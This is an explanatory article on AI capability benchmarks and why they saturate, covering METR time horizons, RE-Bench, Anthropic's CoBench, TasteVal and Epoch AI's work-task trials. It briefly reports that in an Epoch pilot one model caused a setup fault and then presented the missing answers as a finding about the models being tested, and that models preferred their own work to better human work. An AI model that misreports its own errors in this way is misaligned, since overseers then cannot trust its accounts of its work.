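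When GPT-5.4 Pro held the FrontierMath record at 50%, the benchmark's makers thought it would saturate "in the next year or two", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. The hardest tier was finished within months, sooner than they had expected.

### Research tests saturate too

Tests that companies design to measure research ability have the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own had saturated by February 2026. Anthropic instead argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

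In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers stronger models, Anthropic acknowledges that its most concrete task-based evaluations have begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). The company's threshold for concern is progress at twice its pace before AI sped it up. Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Both outlets link the lower confidence to the saturation of the tests.

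Scores on CoBench, one of Anthropic's internal tests, still had room to rise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model has to find the root cause of research problems that came up at Anthropic and that the company has since solved. Anthropic left out the problems that its model Claude Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which keeps scores away from the ceiling. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

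In the CoBench results, two models with similar general scores differed widely in research ability. Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily, scored 62.8%, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On the AECI, Anthropic's own general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of normal progress. The AECI has no ceiling, so saturation in the usual sense isn't the obvious explanation. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. This is only one pair of models, but the result is what one would expect if research ability depends partly on what a company chooses to train for.

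### What a saturated test can't rule out

Safety evaluators often use tests to show what a model can't do. If a test contains tasks that any model capable of automating research could do, a low score shows that a model can't yet automate research. Once models pass, the test can no longer rule this out, and a perfect score doesn't distinguish a model that can barely solve the hardest task from one that could solve much harder ones.

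METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them about research and development. Mythos 5 solved several that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR concluded that it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and would have to develop more hard ones. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread complicated instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. These observations are useful, but they take more judgement to interpret than a low score.

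In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) three months later, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests itself. An evaluator in this position depends much more on the company's cooperation and honesty.

Time horizon becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly every task. METR estimates it by finding where a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, so too few failures leave the upper end open. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and Lee notes that nobody could tell whether the increase was a real acceleration or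 a statistical accident.

Without clear low scores, informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. But it thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic treats as an early warning.

A saturated test still shows that models can do the tasks in it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that a test is worth having even if models saturate it on the day it's released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. That is a good answer to people who think such tests waste money, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to show that a model falls short of a threshold.

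### Harder tests and what they cost

The obvious remedy is a harder test. Epoch AI recommends changing at least one feature of the older test design, for instance by using pictures, longer tasks or work that experts have to mark. Its staff once laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%. Such a test is cheap, but it has little to do with AI research.

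Longer tasks are closer to research but much more expensive. To measure time horizon, evaluators need human baselines, which are records of how long skilled people take to do each task. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if some people fail and have to be replaced. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so the baselines would cost at least $160,000. Specialists who charge $300 an hour would cost close to a million dollars. Even with enough money, Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

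Models also keep improving while people build the test. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and trial runs, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, had planned a very hard benchmark. By May 2026, before its full release, models could already do many of the early tasks, including rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Burnham advises releasing a few hard tasks early and dropping the project if models solve them. AI can also speed up test building, and Adamczewski very roughly guesses that it makes him twice as fast.

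Tests of AI research have two further difficulties, which Epoch AI calls realism and cost. The most important research takes place inside companies that outsiders know little about, and realistic experiments need a lot of computing power. An outside evaluator may be able to afford small experiments, but the results may not carry over to the research inside those companies.

A test can also be too hard. For *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model had up to $300 of computing and 72 hours for each problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Those four models may differ a lot in ability, but the test can't distinguish them because they all scored zero, just as it couldn't if they had all scored 100%. Astra's run cost about $20,000. With larger budgets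 and repeated attempts, it solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

Some tests avoid a fixed maximum by measuring how good a result is. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and Anthropic has a similar code-optimisation task. Human performance is a useful comparison on these tests, but models can exceed it. The scores are harder to interpret, because doubling a program's speed may be easy while the next 10% takes insight. Hardware also limits how fast any program can run. Scores may therefore level off even as models improve.

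Joining old and new tests in an index takes much less work, because most of the scores already exist. Epoch AI reports in *AI in math* that Astra had an ECI of 166 in September 2026, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The index could still separate the leading models after individual tests had saturated. It also showed that Astra had the highest score in mathematics but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164, which the overall ranking hides. But an index needs a steady supply of hard tests, and the small AECI gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 suggests how much research ability it might miss.

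### Flat scores and hidden progress

When models are at a test's ceiling, a flat score doesn't show whether research ability is growing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that research ability grew over the past six months. The models will score about 99% whether or not it grew, so the forecaster should still think the chance is 50% after seeing the score, and needs other evidence to revise it.

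A flat score in the middle of a test's range is some evidence against growth in research ability. Suppose a mid-range score would stay flat 20% of the time if ability were growing and 80% of the time if it were not. A forecaster who began with a 50% chance of growth should lower it to 20% after seeing a flat score.

CoBench also provides a real case of this, since Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Saturation can't explain the missing gain, because both scores are far below the ceiling. Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview on METR's hard software tasks, so the newer model probably improved in some ways, but it likely improved little or not at all on the skill that CoBench measures.

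## Tests of research tasks with checkable answers

Some tests replace exam questions with pieces of research work, such as making training code run faster, repairing a broken library or finding out why an experiment went wrong. The tasks are checkable, meaning someone can score the result quickly and clearly, usually with a program. They are closer to AI research than general benchmark questions are, and skilled people have tried the same tasks in several of these tests.

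### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with starting code, a goal and a scoring program. In one problem, the solver tries to write faster code for a graphics chip. In another, the solver uses only small training runs to work out which settings would suit a much larger run. The starting code scores 0 and a strong solution that METR prepared scores 1.

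Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. They compared the experts with AI agents (models that can run commands and act on the results) on equal time budgets. An agent might split an eight-hour budget into sixteen half-hour attempts, with only the best one counting. For people, a 32-hour budget consisted of four eight-hour attempts.

With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they tried many ideas before most people had anything working. But extra time helped the agents less than it helped people, who kept learning about the problem and building on their earlier work.

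People have since lost much of that advantage. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

Each of the seven RE-Bench problems takes a person about eight hours, so the test measures little about a model that fails at tasks that take a person more than ten minutes. METR needed tasks of very different lengths to compare models over many years.

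### How to measure a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 other software tasks that take a person between a minute and about 30 hours, and 66 that take less than a minute. One of the tasks under a minute is to pick the file most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a financial program run 30 times faster.

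The measurement starts with people. Skilled people who know the field, but not the particular project, attempt the tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Next, the model attempts the tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

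chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)))

The logarithm makes each doubling of task length an equal step. When a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. A computer finds the horizon and slope that best fit the results.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks the model solves | Chance on the fitted curve |
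|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 8% |

The best fit has a slope of about 0.6 and crosses 50% at one hour, so the model's time horizon is one hour. The curve crosses 80% at only 12 minutes. Because the slope is gentle, halving the length of a task raises the success rate only a little, and it takes 2.3 halvings to get from 50% to 80%. The task is then about one-fifth as long, and Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for real models. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. The model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 18 seconds or less, if the curve holds that far out.

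Even the 80% figure depends on how it is defined. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a commenter who calls METR's calculation "our method" distinguishes the length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time from the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks. The second horizon is shorter because it includes unusually hard tasks. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's analysis gave 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

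AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, uses METR's estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to show how easily a time horizon can be misread. The model may finish a task that takes a person five hours in much less time. The figure also applies only to tasks like METR's, so the model can't necessarily do half of everything that people do in five hours.

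In the 2025 study, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mostly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. The chart of this trend became very influential. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

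### Few long tasks and rough human times

A time horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. METR's curve still put its horizon at 59 minutes, because the model failed every task between two and four hours. That range had only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its models' horizon considerably by training on such contests, without improving them much at anything else.

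METR responded to the shortage in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 became more precise but still ranged from under three hours to about twelve.

The new tasks also changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the estimated trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the set. A one-month difference between two published doubling times may therefore reflect the choice of tasks rather than a change in AI progress.

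Long tasks also have the least reliable human times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. If a task listed at 16 hours takes only 4, a model that solves it looks more capable than it is. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one rough correction for such errors lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The same errors make the fitted curve too flat, so the 80% horizons should perhaps go up by about 20%.

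Other corrections raise the 50% horizon. METR estimates a task's length from the average time of the people who succeed and ignores those who fail, even though only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the main set of software tasks succeeded. If people give up on a task after six hours, it is probably longer than the successful times imply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

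The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles too, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would matter more. If METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, they would have finished faster than a typical professional. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the newest models' true horizons would be longer, and their growth faster, than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

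Treating every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step is also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

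The chart probably overstates how much models improved between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months later. In METR's January figures, the horizon rises from about 6 minutes to about an hour between the two models, but most of that increase lies in the range where Fithian found little change in difficulty. This problem doesn't affect the later growth on the chart.

### The November 2026 update

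By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed, so its November update added harder ones, including tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). On the new checkable tasks, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

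Much of this apparent acceleration happened before 2026. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2024, METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about 3.6 months, and the January set gave 89 days. The November figure fits the trend since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up again in 2026.

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The November result of 27 hours is close to the original forecast. The tasks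 have changed, so the comparison is loose, but it illustrates how much one noisy estimate can change expectations.

Small differences in the doubling time change forecasts a lot. Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month doubling trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about the middle of 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

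Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when longer tasks are added to a test. The plots show how well the time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI. The November update includes robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. These checks and diagnostics matter more now than in 2025, because the headline figure depends on tasks that take a person several days.

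### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a precise time horizon might not apply to real research. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need little background knowledge, and METR made sure that at least one person could complete each of the original 170. Real projects often have unclear goals, undocumented code and colleagues who change their minds.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* explains why a test made mostly of tidy problems could give time horizons that are too long. The horizons measure difficulty by how long a task takes humans, but a vague two-hour problem may be harder for AI than a tidy one of the same length. Test designers have a practical reason to prefer tidy problems, since a program can score them.

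Kwa and colleagues had looked for this effect. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the situation changed during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, which fits the objection. But they improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth. This partly answers the objection, but even METR's messiest tasks had automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues couldn't rule out slower progress on the full range of work that a software engineer does.

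METR also tested AI agents on changes it needed to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR's human times come from people who are new to a project. If the same ratio applied to the November tasks, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the code 1.5 to 5.4 hours. Its own engineers' time is the more useful comparison for an AI company deciding what to hand over to a model.

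Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. Naam predicted models' METR time horizons from their ECI scores and compared them with the length of task that the same models managed in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

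Some of the gap may come from impossible requests, an objection that Naam discusses. METR screens out impossible tasks, but real users don't. If 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible as written, a model must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve from the invented example, that alone shortens the 80% horizon by another factor of five. If 20% are impossible, a model that completed every possible task would still reach only 80%.

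A factor of five leaves a factor of six or more to explain. Newcomers' slower times and messy work could plausibly account for much of that. Naam also compares the companies' data with horizons predicted from a general index, so errors in the prediction add to the gap. Still, it seems clear that "27 hours" is not the length of assignment that a research team can give a model without supervision.

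### Two tests inside Anthropic

Anthropic's code-optimisation task avoids some of these problems because it has stayed the same from model to model. Each model gets a program that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Anthropic's best model made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster by April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it about 4 times faster.

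The task didn't change, so differences in difficulty can't explain the rise, and the score has no maximum that could have hidden it. But the ratio exaggerates the practical gain. If the original program took 52 minutes, the 2025 model cut that to about 17 and the 2026 model to one, so the earlier model had already saved 35 of the 51 minutes. Companies have presumably spent years speeding up their real training code, which leaves much less to gain.

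The result shows that AI can do this kind of work very well and, for a company with many slow programs, probably very cheaply. But it doesn't make the newer model 13 times as good as a skilled engineer. Anthropic's comparison stops at eight hours, and the experts in RE-Bench improved a lot when they had more time. A person with a month might speed up the code by far more than 4 times.

In the second version of CoBench, a model has to diagnose past research problems at Anthropic, which makes the test far more realistic than one with invented tasks. The answers can be checked only because the company's staff have already found the causes, so the test leaves out problems they never solved. It also leaves out the earlier step of noticing that a result looks suspicious, which can be the hardest part.

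Anthropic judges that a model that could fully replace its research staff would score 85%. A model could also reach that score by becoming excellent at diagnosis while remaining poor at choosing what to study, so 85% would be a warning sign more than proof. If replacing the staff requires being good at diagnosis, a low score is stronger evidence that a model can't do it, so Model 2, at 62.8%, probably can't yet.

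Leaving out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview reliably solved also put that model at a disadvantage, since problems that were easy for other models but hard for Mythos Preview stayed in the set. Mythos Preview still scored higher than the newer Claude Mythos 5, and its lead might have been larger on an unfiltered set.

### What these tests add to a general index

Time horizon and the ECI use nearly the same S-shaped curve, but METR measures difficulty by the time people need, a unit that is meaningful outside AI. The difference between an afternoon's work and a week's is easier to picture than an increase from 160 to 165 on the ECI. However, human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI, as Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows. Research tests can also reveal strengths that an overall score averages out, such as Model 2's large lead over Mythos 5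 on CoBench.

However, the two kinds of measure aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both the ECI and time horizons appeared to speed up in 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that this may come from a shared measurement flaw, in which case neither confirms the other. Fithian's result could partly explain the speedup in time horizons, since models were then passing through the easy stretch. It can't explain the speedup in the ECI, which isn't built on human times.

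A more likely common factor is the choice of tasks. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a program can do the scoring, so skills that are easy to test automatically are also easy to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up similarly.

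Much of a research engineer's work can also be checked, so gains on these tests reflect real progress on that part of the job. The gains may not extend to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

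## Tests of open-ended research work and judgement

Tests that a program can score leave out many of a researcher's decisions, such as which problem deserves a month of work, whether a surprising result is real and which findings matter. Researchers call skill at making these decisions research judgement or research taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which describes an early test called TastyBench, explains that good taste works like extra computing power, because a model that picks the right experiments learns more with the same computers.

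### Why judgement is hard to score

A test needs known answers to score against, and open research questions don't have them yet. Test designers could wait to see how each idea turns out, but that can take months or years. They can instead use finished research, as TastyBench did by treating citations as a sign of good judgement. However, citations also depend on how well known the researchers are and how popular the topic is, and a model's training data may include the outcome.

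Designers can also ask experts to judge the work, but experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was initially 53%, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Even on the final 92 pairs, where the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement was only 77%.

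The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The comparison may also favour people, who could discuss the proposals with a colleague. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

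The same problems make judgement hard to train. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program that checks a piece of code in a minute can score 1,440 attempts a day on one machine, while a research direction that takes three months to show results gives four scores a year. Even a clear success doesn't show which of a hundred decisions caused it. A company could train a model on experts' ratings instead, but the model would also learn the experts' mistakes.

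Some evidence suggests that gains stay close to what companies train for. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators doubts that taste learned on checkable problems will carry over to problems that are hard to check. Even training for one hard-to-check benchmark may not help much with others, since models would probably already be much stronger if it did.

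### Eight research problems and a fixed coder

One part of research judgement has improved quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions once somebody else has chosen the problem. Its eight AI research tasks are secret so that companies can't train on them. In a published example that wasn't used in the test, the task is to choose training text for a small language model from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A researcher might test which pages to filter out, or how often to repeat the small amount of text in Zulu.

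The model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results. The model sees a score on practice data, but its final result depends on test data that it never sees. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Using a separate coding agent largely keeps the model's coding skill out of the results. It doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it both designed the experiments and wrote the code.

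Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same coding agent and budgets as the models. The experts could spend 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline for each task was the best human attempt, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's work.

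### How TasteVal calculates efficiency

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count the full 40 hours for the weaker run, but only the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score.

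This makes the multiplier very sensitive when runs improve quickly at first and then slowly. In this invented example, the stronger run always needs 10 hours to reach the weaker run's final score:

| Expert's final score | Model's final score | Hours counted for expert | Hours counted for model | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 1.02 | 1.01 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

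The expert's result is only 2% better in the second row, but the multiplier is 16 times smaller. This may be one reason multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a 4 and a 0.25 average out to 1. When a model is far from the expert level, they compare it with an older or newer reference model and convert the result.

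Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably more efficient than the best experts, though perhaps only slightly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval included 1, so it may not have been more efficient than them. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's pay.

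The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), though the faster trend covers less than a year. The quality of the final results, measured without regard to chip time, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be real. When the last improvements take many hours, a slightly better researcher reaches the old result much sooner. That saves a company a lot of chip time, but it doesn't mean the best result a model can find is improving just as quickly.

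Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model check 540 of the models' chosen solutions for new ideas. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature, and a check of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. But the experts hadn't invented anything by this standard. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component substantially. TasteVal therefore can't show whether people are still better at inventing methods.

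The models showed one weakness in judgement. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require deciding what is worth measuring. Models designed new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own work, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

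Although METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Both verdicts can be true if a design can be acceptable without being one that METR would want to use. In that case, a count of useful designs would not show the year's progress, just as a very hard mathematics test does not show progress when nearly every model scores zero.

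In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and, as METR (2026) reports, Claude Opus 5.5. Such a test can measure how closely a model's judgements match the ratings. Judging arguments well is relevant to AI safety research, where people often have to assess arguments about future systems they can't yet test.

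METR has seen similar weaknesses in longer work. In June, it found that Claude Mythos 5 prioritized the wrong information and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read every answer, which keeps the samples small, and their standards may change from year to year. It is also impossible to calculate a doubling time from ratings like "borderline" and "clearly below".

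### Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level when they analysed a data centre.

In an earlier round in October, each task had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work, and the score was the share of items that a model's work satisfied (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. The round had six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

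One of the October failures came from a small pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

In November, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a good reason to have people mark the work, even though that is slow.

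Epoch AI's standard is strict because a model must satisfy every item in a task's rubric to pass. If each rubric had 20 items and a model satisfied each item 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a given task only about 2% of the time and would most likely fail all 11. A much weaker model would fail them all too, so average scores are a better measure of progress than the number of tasks passed.

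The results can also leave out tasks that models pass. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work.

### What a general index predicts about this work

Models with similar ECI scores performed equally well in one round of Epoch AI's tasks and very differently in the next. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close on the ECI and both scored 65%. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also roughly tie on the ECI, but in November GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

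Mathematics may account for part of the gap. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra's high ECI in September was due in large part to a record mathematics score of 170. Skill at very hard mathematics probably matters little for planning a project or writing a clear research note. If GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar pattern of scores, its ECI may overstate how useful it would be at Epoch AI.

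But a dozen or so tasks can't measure the gap precisely. Suppose the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. With 11 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 would be a little more than twice the standard error. The gap is probably real, but replacing a few tasks could make it much smaller. So few tasks also can't show which missing skill causes it. Epoch AI's work includes articles and graphics but not the training of leading models, so a model could do poorly on Epoch AI's tasks and still be very useful to a team that trains models.

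*TASTE* gives similar but weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance even though they were among the leaders on general tests of independent computer work. However, the margins of error are too wide to conclude that Fable 5 has better judgement than they do.

TasteVal's results follow ECI scores much more closely. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted compute multipliers against ECI scores and fitted two straight lines, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for later models. The lines explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points among the earlier models and every 4.6 points among the later ones.

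A forecast based on the old relationship would have got the direction right but badly underestimated the improvement. The close fit also covers models released over three years, so some of it comes from both measures rising over time. These results suggest that the ECI is a reasonable guide to whether research ability has grown over several years, but a poor way to choose between two current models for a research job.

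### Why models beat experts in one test and fail another

TasteVal puts the best model ahead of experts, while METR and Epoch AI found weak judgement. The choice of model can't fully explain this, because Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal but was only "borderline" at designing evaluations for METR. The tests also differ in length, feedback and marking:

| Test | What the model has to judge | Automatic score during the task | Who or what marks the result |
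|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Which experiments to run on a given problem | Yes | A program |
| *TASTE* | Which of two research proposals is better | No | Comparison with experts' preferences |
| METR's evaluation designs | What to measure and how | No | METR's researchers |
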